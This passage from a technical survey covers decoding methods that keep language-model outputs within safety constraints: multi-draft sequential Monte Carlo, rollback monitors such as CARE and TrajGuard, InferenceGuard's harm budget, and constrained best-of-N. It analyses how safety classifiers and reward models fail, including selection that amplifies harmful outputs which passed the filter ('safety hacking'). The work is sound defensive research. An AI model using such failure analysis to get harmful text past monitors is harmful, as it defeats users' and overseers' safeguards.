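A decoder that filters tokens writes a single response and can't go back, so one badly chosen opening can leave it with no safe way to finish. The decoder can instead write several drafts at once and drop those that go wrong, or delete the last stretch of a single draft and write it again.

### Growing K drafts together

Statisticians call the first approach sequential Monte Carlo. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with about as much computation as beam search, an older method that keeps the few most probable drafts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) extended it to goals that depend only on the finished response, such as a reward or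 a safety verdict.

The decoder keeps K drafts, each with a weight that starts at 1. It also needs a score U that estimates, for any unfinished text, how well the text will turn out. For every token, it takes three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by U after the token divided by U before it.
3. Draw K drafts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then reset all weights to 1. This step copies promising drafts and drops poor ones.

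At the last token, the decoder skips step 3 and replaces the final value of U with the exact factor, which is exp(β × reward) if the finished response passes the safety test and 0 if it fails. It then returns one draft, sampled with probability proportional to its weight.

Over a whole response, the intermediate values of U cancel, as V did in the exact token rule. A poor U therefore leaves the target unchanged but increases the number of drafts needed to get close to it. Zhao and colleagues call U a twist function and prove that the ideal one is the average of the final factor over all the ways the base model could finish the text. With a hard constraint and a reward tilt, this average is W from the exact token rule. They train a small model to approximate it.

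The decoder can also draw tokens from another distribution if it multiplies the weight by the token's base probability divided by the probability it was drawn with. Zhao and colleagues recommend a distribution that already favours tokens with a high U, because drawing from the base model may require many drafts.

### What holds for any number of drafts

The decoder never picks a draft with weight zero. If it abstains when all the final weights are zero, every response it returns has passed the safety test, regardless of K or the quality of U and the reward model.

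The mix of responses does depend on K. Take the earlier example with four responses, where A and B are safe, C and D are harmful, and β = 1. Suppose that the decoder draws K whole responses, weights them at the end and returns one:

| Drafts K | Nothing to return | Share of B among returned responses | Harmful responses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 41.7% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 49.4% | 0 |
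| 10 | practically 0 | 54.5% | 0 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 57.3% | 0 |
| Exact target | 0 | 57.6% | 0 |

With one draft, the decoder has nothing to choose between, so the reward has no effect and the output follows the base model's distribution restricted to safe responses. As the number of drafts K grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted target. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) cites a result that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produces the drafts. That divergence is 0.229 here, so ten drafts come close to the target. A divergence of 10 would require on the order of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, drafts.

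The zeros in the last column assume a perfect test. With the imperfect test and hostile prompt from earlier, 31% of accepted responses were harmful. If the harmful responses scored one point higher than the safe ones, a tilt of β = 2 would raise the harmful share towards 77% as K grew. Adding drafts would then bring the output closer to the target but make it less safe.

### Why unfinished drafts are worth checking

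Suppose a response has ten paragraphs, each with a 20% chance of turning the text harmful. Only 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of responses end safely. If the decoder writes ten full drafts and tests them at the end, all ten fail 32% of the time. If it tests after every paragraph and replaces failed drafts with copies of surviving ones, it runs out of drafts only when all ten fail at the same paragraph, which happens in about one in a million responses.

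Dropping a draft early preserves the target distribution only if a text that fails the test can't pass it later. Loula and colleagues guarantee this by definition, since a score that is zero for an unfinished text must be zero for every continuation. For harm, this property is an assumption. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a harmful response as one that stays harmful whatever follows, by analogy with a robot that has already hit an obstacle. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a similar assumption to prove that checking a response claim by claim reproduces the truncated distribution exactly.

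The assumption holds for working instructions for a weapon, since later text can't make them safe. It holds less well for judgments that depend on context. A classifier might flag a story halfway through a villain's threat but pass the complete story. Dropping that draft loses a safe response but doesn't let a harmful one through, so the hard constraint still holds and only the mix of answers changes. The finished text must still be tested, because a check on a fragment can miss harm that appears later.

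After many rounds of copying, all K drafts may descend from the same opening, and if that opening is a dead end, they all fail together. Loula and colleagues therefore copy and drop drafts only when the weights are very uneven. They measure this by the effective number of drafts, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and they copy and drop drafts when it falls below a threshold such as K/3.

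When every draft fails, the decoder has to abstain or start again, as with whole responses.

### Reading the acceptance rate from the weights

The weights also show how hard the prompt was. If every weight is 0 or 1, the average weight after each step is the share of drafts that survived it. The product of these averages estimates q, the base model's acceptance rate. In the ten-paragraph example, if 8, 7 and 9 of the ten drafts survive the first three paragraphs, the estimate so far is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the true value is 0.512.

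Zhao and colleagues prove that this product is unbiased, or correct on average over many runs, for any K and any U. With a reward tilt, the product estimates the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's responses, counting rejected ones as zero. To recover q, the decoder multiplies this estimate by the weighted average of exp(−β × reward) over the final drafts. In the four-response example, the exact values of these averages are 3.848 and 0.234, which multiply to 0.90, the share of safe responses.

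A low estimate suggests a hostile prompt, so an operator could refuse the prompt whenever the estimate falls below some threshold, even if one draft has passed. But the estimate from a single run can be far off. For example, it is zero if all drafts fail, although q may be positive.

The same estimate can show how far the sampler is from its target. The estimate's logarithm is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the true value. With one exact sample from the target, Zhao and colleagues also construct an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output and the target. An operator could get the exact sample by rejection sampling on prompts where q is not too small. In their own safety experiment, Zhao and colleagues steered a model towards undesirable outputs, the opposite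 of what a safety filter does. Developers can use such outputs for training and for testing a model's defences.

### Correcting the distortion of a mask

Masking makes some openings too common because it doesn't account for how little probability the base model gives to the allowed tokens that follow them. To correct this, the decoder multiplies each draft's weight at every token by the total base probability of the tokens the mask allowed.

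In the earlier two-token example, drafts that begin with a get a weight of 0.01, and drafts that begin with b get a weight of 1. With one draft, the weights have no effect, and 50% of responses still begin with a. That share falls to 25% with two drafts and about 1.4% with ten, compared with 1% under the exact target.

Computing the allowed share normally means checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, estimate it from a few checks:

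1. Draw a token from the base model. If the constraint forbids it, remove it from the vocabulary for this step and draw again, until a token passes. That token extends the draft.
2. Add up the base probabilities of the tokens removed so far, and call the sum ψ.
3. Continue drawing in the same way until a token passes for the second time. It may be the same token as before.
4. If n tokens failed in both rounds together, estimate the allowed share as (1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

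For example, suppose the allowed token has a probability of 30% and two forbidden tokens have 60% and 10%. If the first round removes the 60% token and then finds the allowed one, and the second round finds the allowed token immediately, the estimate is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Other runs give higher or lower values, but the average over all possible runs is exactly 0.3. Unbiased estimates are enough for the weights to lead to the right target. In Lipkin and colleagues' tests, the method usually checked only two or three tokens per step.

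### Accuracy and running time

Both groups tested rules about syntax and content, such as valid database queries, working Python code and well-formed molecules. Neither tested harm.

Loula and colleagues apply fast constraints as a mask and put slow ones into the weights. In the data-science task, for example, they run the unfinished program on a test case and give zero weight to any draft that causes an error. They used models from 2024 and ten drafts. The molecule scores measure how drug-like the molecules are, and the other figures measure accuracy.

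| Task | Base model | Mask only | Weights applied at the end | Weights with copying during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 6.3% | 8.6% | 25.7% | 41.9% |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Python for data science | 21.3% | no mask used | 34.6% | 40.7% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 53.1% | 55.9% | 61.8% | 62.0% |

Copying drafts during writing clearly helped on three of the four tasks. On three tasks, it also did as well as weighting at the end while using a tenth as many drafts. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. That could add about nine seconds to a 300-token answer, though Loula and colleagues call the delay per token minimal.

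Lipkin and colleagues measured accuracy and the seconds needed per example. Their own method used five drafts here, and the whole-response check used ten.

| Task | Base model | One draft, constrained | Whole responses checked at the end | Five drafts, constrained and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 53.0%, 0.79 s | 56.9%, 1.07 s | 60.0%, 2.76 s | 60.8%, 5.33 s |
| JSON | 68.3%, 2.37 s | 78.1%, 3.78 s | 84.5%, 6.24 s | 90.3%, 10.51 s |
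| Planning goals | 3.2%, 1.07 s | 18.0%, 0.77 s | 20.5%, 4.55 s | 52.8%, 2.62 s |
| Molecules | 0.15, 0.52 s | 0.57, 0.58 s | 0.54, 1.96 s | 0.57, 1.52 s |
| Text patterns | 57.0%, 0.10 s | 99.3%, 0.13 s | 78.1%, 0.28 s | 99.0%, 0.36 s |

Checking the whole vocabulary was feasible only for text patterns, where it took 6.91 seconds per example, about 50 times as long as a single constrained draft. Extra drafts helped mainly on planning goals and JSON. For SQL, checking finished responses did about as well in half the time. For molecules and patterns, several drafts did no better than one, which Lipkin and colleagues attribute partly to the quality of the constraint check. In those two tasks, the check allows an unfinished text only if a valid ending exists, so a draft never reaches a dead end.

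No classifier can give that assurance about harm. A safety decoder is therefore more like the planning task than the pattern task. Its checks miss some dead ends, and it has more to gain from keeping several drafts. But the grammar and simulation checks are far more reliable than a harm classifier, so the accuracy figures don't predict how much harm the same method would prevent.

### Deleting the last stretch and writing it again

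Rollback keeps a single draft. A monitor checks the text as the model writes it, and when it flags something, the decoder deletes the most recent text and the model writes a replacement. To hide this from the user, the system holds the newest tokens in a buffer before showing them.

Rollback needs much less writing than starting over. In the ten-paragraph example, the model writes an average of 12.5 paragraphs per finished response if it rewrites only the failed paragraph, and about 42 if it starts again from the prompt after every failure.

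Rolling back saves computation but can distort the mix of responses. If the decoder redraws a stretch until it passes, it samples correctly from the passing versions of that stretch but never reconsiders the earlier text, just as masking never reconsiders earlier tokens. In the two-token example, half of all responses would again begin with "a", and the decoder would try about 100 endings for each before finding a safe one. The ten-paragraph example avoids this distortion only because every surviving opening has the same chance of ending safely.

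Restarting from the prompt avoids the problem because it is ordinary rejection sampling. *InfAlign* (2024) studies a variant called rewind-and-repeat, which draws complete responses until one reaches a reward threshold, with a limit of 32 attempts.

A decoder could also correct the distortion by keeping several drafts and weighting each by its chance of passing. Lipkin and colleagues give a simple way to estimate this chance for stretches of text as well as single tokens. After a stretch passes, the decoder redraws it until another version passes. If n attempts failed in total, before and after the first pass, 1/(n + 1) is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a stretch passes. The extra attempts use up some of the computation that rollback saves.

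### Rollback in practice

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested rollback with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, on prompts from BeaverTails. In the main experiments, the buffer held 40 tokens, a safety classifier checked the text every 20 tokens, and the decoder rewrote a flagged buffer up to five times. They compared four ways of rewriting:

- Plain resampling draws the buffer again with the same settings.
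- Contrastive decoding subtracts the token scores of an uncensored model from the base model's.
- ARGS again adds a score to the likeliest tokens, here the classifier's.
- Introspection, their own method, asks the model to criticise what it has just written. The critique begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and becomes part of the visible response.

Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the response to one GPT-4o had written. Waiting is the average number of tokens the user waits for, including the initial buffer and every rewrite.

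| Method | Responses flagged as harmful | Quality | Waiting, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Rollback, ARGS | 6.59% | 56.2 | 61 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Rollback, introspection | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

Without intervention, the classifier flagged 12.28% of responses. Applying contrastive decoding to every token reduced this to 6.55%, but quality fell almost to zero. Rolling back first and intervening only where the classifier flagged a problem was safer and reduced quality much less.

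Plain resampling removed less than a fifth of the flagged responses, even with five attempts. If each response needed one successful rewrite and attempts were independent, about 96% of attempts would have failed. One likely reason is that the text already shown had committed the model to a harmful answer. The buffer size results support this, since going further back helped more than trying again. With a 20-token buffer and up to 28 rewrites, the rate levelled off at about 4.5%. With a single rewrite and buffers of up to 60 tokens, it fell to about 1%, though users waited around 120 tokens.

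The same classifier monitored the writing and counted the harmful responses, so the figures leave out any harm that it misses. The responses it counted as harmful reached the user because CARE lets the model continue writing after the last failed attempt. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore offers no absolute guarantee and suggest a refusal as an alternative. Refusing after a final check would have brought the first column to zero, because the classifier would have rejected every response it counted as harmful. CARE would then have refused about 4.5% of these prompts with introspection and 10% with plain resampling. The user might still have read part of the harmful text, since text that has left the buffer is already on the screen.

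The three measures also don't include how often the classifier interrupts a harmless answer. Waiting is measured in tokens, so it excludes the classifier's own running time, even though the classifier has 13 billion parameters and the model it monitors has 7 billion. In a lower-latency version, the decoder rolls back once, then applies the intervention to the rest of the response without further checks. With strong contrastive decoding, this version reduced waiting to 40 tokens and flagged responses to 3.54%, but quality fell to 45.4.

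A lighter monitor can reduce the computation needed for checking. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the model's internal activations over a sliding window of recent tokens and separately checks the text's meaning only when the risk stays above a threshold. It can then stop or constrain the rest of the response. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak attack on open models, it blocked 95% on average, with a false-alarm rate below 1.5%. Checking took about 5.2 milliseconds per token, or 1.6 seconds for a 300-token answer. Because *TrajGuard* acts only after the risk persists, a rollback decoder that used it would need a buffer long enough to cover the delay.

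## Tracking a safety budget to claim almost-sure safety

A decoder that drops or rewrites bad drafts can guarantee that its output meets a hard constraint only if it also has a final test and the option to refuse. Ji and colleagues make a stronger claim for InferenceGuard, which extends many drafts in parallel and gives each one a limited budget of harm. They prove that the best policy under this budget is safe almost surely and earns as much reward as the budget allows. The proof holds for an ideal decoder, but the decoder they built exceeded the budget on 9% of prompts with one of the two base models they first tested.

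### A budget that only runs down

Ji and colleagues treat writing as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and a policy is a rule for choosing that token. Each response has two kinds of cost:

- The task cost is the negative of the reward. It applies once, when the response ends.
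- The safety cost applies at every token, so that the decoder can detect harm before the response is complete.

The usual aim in such a process is to minimize expected task cost while keeping expected total safety cost within a budget d. The paper instead requires every response to stay within the budget.

To enforce this, they adapt safety-state augmentation, which Sootla and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning in 2022. The decoder adds the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d, and after a token with safety cost c it becomes

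new z = (z − c) / γ

The experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.999, so later harm counts slightly less. A cost at token 128 counts 88% as much as the same cost at the start. Without discounting, the rule subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. If the budget is 10 and three passages cost 3, 4 and 5, the remaining budget is 7, then 3, then −2.

The method assumes that safety costs are never negative, so a draft's total cost never falls. A decoder can therefore drop a draft as soon as it uses up its budget, without losing any response that would have passed.

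The last step makes the task cost infinite once the remaining budget z reaches zero or below, and leaves it unchanged until then. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single cost to minimize.

That objective has no KL penalty for diverging from the base model, so its optimum is the highest-reward response within the budget rather than a reward tilt. In the earlier example with four responses, the optimal policy would always return B, the better of the two safe answers, while the tilt with β = 1 returns B 57.6% of the time.

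### Why an infinite cost rules out violations

Exceeding the budget has infinite cost, so a policy with any nonzero probability of exceeding it has infinite expected cost. A policy with finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget almost surely.

The safety claim mostly restates its premise, that the policy has a finite expected cost. If task costs are bounded, this is true exactly when the policy never exceeds the budget. Even a policy that always returned the same harmless refusal would meet this condition. Minimizing the cost selects the policy with the highest expected reward among those that never exceed the budget.

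Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real decoder needs three conditions:

- Some policy stays within the budget. In theory a policy may write any text, including a refusal, so this fails only if the cost model assigns every possible reply a total above the budget.
- The decoder finds the optimal policy, or at least one that never exceeds the budget.
- The cost model is right about what is harmful. The theorem limits the total of its scores, whatever those scores measure.

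Ji and colleagues also prove that a decoder can search for the optimal policy using the base model's internal activations instead of the text. The proof assumes that the activations and the remaining budget contain everything that determines the costs and the next state, and it compares only policies that choose tokens based on the activations.

### What a finite penalty guarantees

No program can minimize an infinite cost, so in practice the decoder replaces infinity with a large number n. To see how much safety this preserves, we can ignore discounting and, if needed, add a constant to the task costs so that none is negative. Let J be the expected task cost of some policy that never exceeds the budget.

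The optimal policy under the penalty n has an expected cost of at most J, because the safe policy was also available. Its expected cost is also at least n × v, because each violation costs at least n. Together these give

v ≤ J / n

For example, if a refusal has a task cost of 5, a penalty of 1,000 limits violations to 0.5%, and a penalty of 5 million limits them to one in a million. With a discount factor of 0.999 and responses of at most 128 tokens, the bound grows by at most 14%.

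If the policy can choose every token freely, a large enough finite n makes v exactly zero. Every violating response has a cost of at least n, so once n exceeds the task cost of one safe response, the optimal policy never picks a violating one. The earlier result that a finite penalty always leaves some harmful text possible doesn't apply here, because this objective has no KL penalty.

If the search falls short of the optimum and the policy's expected cost exceeds the optimal cost by ε, its violation probability is at most (J + ε) / n. A larger n therefore helps only if ε stays small relative to n. A decoder that fails to find a safe draft for 9% of prompts incurs the penalty on those prompts, so ε is about 9% of n, and raising n cannot bring the bound below about 9%.

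### What InferenceGuard does

InferenceGuard builds on beam search. In the main experiments, it writes at most 128 tokens, in four rounds of 32:

1. It samples 128 continuations of the current drafts from the base model.
2. It scores each continuation for safety and expected reward.
3. If none of them passes the safety check, it samples a second set. This time, it heavily penalizes every token that a failed continuation used at the same position.
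4. It keeps the best quarter of the continuations and starts the next round.

After the last round, it returns the draft with the best score.

A critic with about 0.7 billion parameters can score unfinished drafts. It takes the base model's activations and the remaining budget as input, and predicts whether any budget will remain at the end and what the final task cost will be. It was trained on five base-model responses to each training prompt. Its safety prediction estimates V, where "safe" means within budget. Value-filtered decoding applies a threshold to the same kind of estimate at every token.

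If the critic predicts a chance above 0.5 of staying within budget, the draft's score is its predicted task cost. Otherwise the score is the penalty n. At the end of the response, the decoder uses the actual running total instead of the critic's safety prediction. When the cost model can score unfinished text, the decoder can also use the running total throughout, with or without the critic.

| | Theorem | InferenceGuard |
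|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Every possible token | 128 sampled continuations per attempt |
| Assumed future | The best possible continuation | What the base model would probably write |
| Drafts expected to exceed the budget | Infinite cost | A finite penalty, which ranks them last |
| No safe draft found | Outside the theorem | Returns an over-budget draft |

The cut-off does not account for degrees of risk. A draft with a 51% chance of staying within budget outranks one with a 99% chance if its predicted reward is slightly higher, while a draft with a 49% chance gets the penalty even if a careful search could have finished it safely.

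The fallback in the last row breaks the hard constraint by returning an over-budget draft. The decoder has the running total when it finishes, so it could return a refusal instead. It would then meet the constraint, as measured by the cost model, without needing an optimal policy or an infinite penalty.

### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues first tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10. They used two base models, Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model without safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which its developers had already trained for safety. They compared InferenceGuard with best-of-N, beam search and ARGS, and gave each of these baselines a Lagrangian penalty with weight λ = 5. They also built versions of best-of-N and beam search that use the remaining budget instead of a penalty.

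The table gives the average reward, the share of responses within budget and the seconds per response. Best-of-N uses 200 draws, and the beam searches use 128 beams.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.15 | 29.47% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N, penalty | 5.25 | 54.2% | 58 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
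| Beam search, penalty | 6.58 | 50.19% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.35% | 64 |
| ARGS, penalty | 3.21 | 75.8% | 111 | 2.26 | 81% | 127 |
| Best-of-N, budget | 7.51 | 60.07% | 58 | 9.01 | 97.76% | 58 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 58.89% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.36% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | 88.14% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.04% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

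On Beaver, InferenceGuard kept every response within budget and earned almost the highest reward in the table. On Alpaca, it was much safer than the other methods but earned less reward than the budget versions of best-of-N and beam search. InferenceGuard took about 65 times as long as the unsteered Alpaca model and more than 30 times as long as unsteered Beaver.

Alpaca's failures were concentrated on certain prompts. With the budget rule, 500 complete draws produced a response within budget for only 66% of prompts. If 1% of responses to the remaining prompts had been within budget, 500 draws would have had a greater than 99% chance of including one, so the true rate was probably far lower. InferenceGuard reached 91% in half the time.

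Much of that gain seems to come from the second sampling attempt, since beam search with the same budget reached only 59%. The second attempt moves the text away from what the base model would normally write, because 128 failed continuations probably already include most of the natural words at each position. In one published example of the effect on quality, the steered Alpaca model was asked how to make someone doubt their self-worth and began, "By and large, there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves."

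The comparison with penalties has two weaknesses. The team set λ by hand, mostly at 5, so the results don't show how a calibrated penalty such as LARA's would perform. The baselines may also have optimized a different quantity from the one used to judge them. The unsteered Alpaca model had an average cost of 1.33, yet about 70% of its responses exceeded a total of 10. If both figures came from the same total, the other responses would have to average below about −19. The average cost is therefore probably a single score for the finished response, while the budget applies to the running total. Best-of-500 with a penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard (−1.27 against −1.01) but kept only 52% of its responses within budget.

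The negative averages may also conflict with the theory, which requires costs of zero or more. If the decoder adds negative scores to the running total and checks it only at the end of each 32-token block, it could accept a response that exceeded the budget between checks.

As in the CARE experiments, the same cost-model test guided the decoder and judged the results, so the 100% on Beaver doesn't account for any harm that the cost model misses. Results on a finite set of prompts also can't show that the violation probability is zero on other prompts.

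### The revised paper and its narrower claim

The figures changed as the paper developed. In June 2025, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, reported new results and covered two more base models:

| Base model | Prompts | Within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 94.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF | 98.45% |
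| Vicuna-7B | HEx-PHI, 330 harmful instructions | 98.97% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 100% |

The team used a critic trained on HH-RLHF for HEx-PHI, so that result is some evidence that the critic works on prompts from another source. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) published the work in Transactions on Machine Learning Research as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

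Ji and colleagues also narrowed their claim in the June 2025 version. In the first version's abstract, they promised safe responses almost surely. In the revision, they describe this as an aim and limit the formal guarantee to safety "w.r.t. the given cost model". They list the quality of the cost model as a limitation, leave open whether the guarantee holds against jailbreaks, and want to make the algorithm more efficient.

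Within these limits, the theorem gives a strong guarantee. It holds separately for each prompt that has a response within the budget, and the probability is over the policy's random choices.

Even then, "safe" would only mean a total cost of at most 10, so a response containing a mildly harmful passage with a cost of 4 could still qualify. A fixed budget is also stricter for longer responses. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 10 allows an average cost of about 0.08 per token over 128 tokens, but only 0.01 over 1,000 tokens. If the cost model gives ordinary text small positive scores, a long harmless answer can exceed the budget. In the experiments, ARGS often stayed within budget by writing very short answers, which explains its low rewards.

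### Remaining budgets in robot control

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action policies, which turn images and an instruction into movements. Two of the researchers also worked on InferenceGuard. The method again adds the remaining budget to the state, and it counts a possible future as safe only if its cost fits within that budget.

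For each candidate action, their ideal rule multiplies together the policy's probability of that action, a factor for its immediate reward and cost, and what they call the feasible-future mass. This mass is the average reward-and-cost weight over all the ways the policy might continue, counting any that fail the task or break the budget as zero. With no weighting, it is the probability of completing the task safely, the counterpart of V. It is harder to estimate for robots because the next state depends on the physical world as well as on the chosen action.

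The practical decoder, VICS-G, replaces the feasible-future mass with a rough score based on recent failures and costs, and it reconsiders an action only when a warning rule triggers. In six simulated settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the task success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's. Violations still occurred in every setting. A more cautious decoder had lower costs, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points and its episodes were shorter.

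Nguyen and colleagues prove a guarantee for one decision at a time. If the decoder's scores are accurate enough and a viable candidate ranks above every dead end, the action it picks is close to the best one available at that moment. The guarantee doesn't apply when the warning rule fails to trigger, and the policy may then take an action with no safe way to finish.

They state that each action changes the next state and the next set of candidates, so a guarantee for the whole run would also require a common limit on the errors in every state the robot might reach. It would also need a proof connecting the separate decisions. They don't assume either condition. Even if each decision had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, up to 13% of 130-step episodes could contain one.

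## Picking the best-scoring response among those that pass

Constrained best-of-N, as Wachi and colleagues call it, draws N complete responses from the base model, drops those that fail the safety test, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. If nothing passes, it abstains. This is much simpler than InferenceGuard, which needs a budget, a critic and a beam search.

The rate of harmful responses depends on contamination and amplification. Contamination, κ, is the probability that an accepted response is harmful. Amplification is the increase in harm when the reward model prefers harmful accepted responses to safe ones. Rejection sampling ignores the reward, so it returns harmful responses at rate κ. Selecting by reward can raise or lower that rate.

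### How far a reward tilt can raise contamination

The combined target applies a reward tilt to the accepted responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilt multiplies the probability of each response by a factor between 1 and exp(βR). In the worst case, every harmful accepted response scores R and every safe one scores 0. Therefore

odds of harm after the tilt ≤ exp(βR) × κ / (1 − κ)

For example, if κ is 0.1% and βR is 3, the odds rise from about 0.001 to at most 0.0201, a probability of about 2%. The table gives the maximum for other values. The last row uses the hostile prompt's contamination from the earlier resampling example.

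| Contamination κ | βR = 1 | βR = 3 | βR = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 31.5% | 56% | 90% | 99% |

The ceiling is pessimistic because some safe responses usually score well too. If the safe accepted responses had rewards spread evenly between 0 and R, the tilt with βR = 3 would raise contamination from 0.1% to at most 0.32%.

A decoder can approximate the tilt by soft selection, which picks one of the accepted responses with probability proportional to exp(βr), as in the earlier example with K drafts. This adds a safety test to the method of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), whose λ is 1/β.

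The ceiling holds for any number of draws. If a share z of the accepted draws is harmful, the decoder picks a harmful one with probability at most E × z / (1 + (E − 1) × z), where E = exp(βR). This bound is concave in z, and z averages κ, so the bound's average over random values of z is at most its value at z = κ, which is the ceiling.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence between the exact tilt and the output is at most sinh²(β/2)/n, where n is the number of accepted draws. This guarantees a divergence below 0.1 with 46 accepted draws at β = 3 and about 55,000 at β = 10.

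### Why best-of-N has no fixed ceiling

Taking the highest reward is a stronger form of selection. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the resulting distribution when no two responses have the same reward:

probability under best-of-n = n × Q^(n−1) × base probability

Q is the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than this one. Q is close to 1 for the top-scoring responses, so their probability rises almost n-fold. Among accepted responses, the same selection can raise the probability of harmful text to as much as nκ. This limit rises with every extra draw, and once n reaches 1/κ it no longer restricts anything.

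The table compares the two kinds of selection at 0.1% contamination in the worst case, where every harmful accepted response outscores every safe one by R.

| Accepted draws | Harmful, best-of-N | Harmful, soft selection with βR = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 2.0% |

Best-of-N also ignores the size of a reward difference. It picks a harmful response that outscores the safe ones by 0.001 as surely as one that outscores them by 10, while a gap of 0.001 has little effect on a tilt. Wachi and colleagues use this in an example with only two possible responses. The base model writes a safe one with probability 1 − ε and a harmful one with probability ε, the safety test accepts both, and the harmful one has a slightly higher reward. Best-of-N then returns the harmful response whenever it appears among the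 N draws, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.1%, about 3,000 draws make this 95% likely.

In this case, the average errors of the safety test and the reward model both shrink in proportion to the square root of ε, so both can be almost perfect on average. With a larger N, the pipeline still finds the one response that both misjudge. An operator therefore can't work out from the filter's accuracy how safe the pipeline will be at a large N.

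### When harmful responses win

Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when a decoder returns a harmful response that passes the safety test. Their main theorem bounds the probability of safety hacking using the upper tail of the reward scores. For any score t, let T_safe be the probability that one draw from the base model is safe, passes the test and scores above t. Let T_harm be the probability that one draw is harmful, passes the test and scores above t.

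If no safe accepted response scores above t and at least one harmful one does, best-of-N returns a harmful response. For N independent draws, the probability of this event is

(1 − T_safe)^N − (1 − T_safe − T_harm)^N

so safety hacking is at least this likely, whatever t is. Suppose that no safe response ever scores above some t, but 1% of draws are harmful, accepted and above it. Safety hacking then has a probability of at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. Swapping the roles of safe and harmful responses gives a lower bound on the probability of avoiding it, and so an upper bound on safety hacking.

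The bounds are simpler when written in terms of the expected number of responses above t. If N draws contain on average at most 0.1 safe accepted responses and at least 3 harmful ones above some score t, the probability of safety hacking is at least 85%. If they contain on average at least 5 safe ones and at most 0.01 harmful ones, the probability is at most 1.7%.

The theorem about large N follows from the same counts. Suppose each N has a score threshold, which may rise with N, and that as N grows, the expected number of safe responses above the threshold falls to zero while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. Then the probability of safety hacking tends to one. If this holds on 5% of prompts, the overall rate eventually reaches at least 5%.

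The condition can be met if the reward model makes larger errors on harmful accepted responses (false accepts) than on safe ones. Wachi and colleagues prove this for errors with bell-shaped upper tails when the true rewards have a bounded range. The result holds however rare the false accepts are and however much better the safe responses are. Larger errors on false accepts are plausible, since one learned model has already misjudged them, but they aren't guaranteed. If the errors on safe responses have the heavier tail, a larger N favours the safe responses instead.

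All of these results assume independent draws from a fixed base model, so they don't cover beam search, tree search or a model that revises its own drafts. These methods use the scores to choose what to write next. Wachi and colleagues expect that this may amplify errors more strongly, but they haven't measured it.

### The effect in a toy problem

In a simulation, Wachi and colleagues gave each draw a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being harmful and accepted, and a 60% chance of failing the test. The true reward was 0.8 for the safe accepted responses and 0.2 for the harmful ones. The learned reward was the true reward plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for harmful ones.

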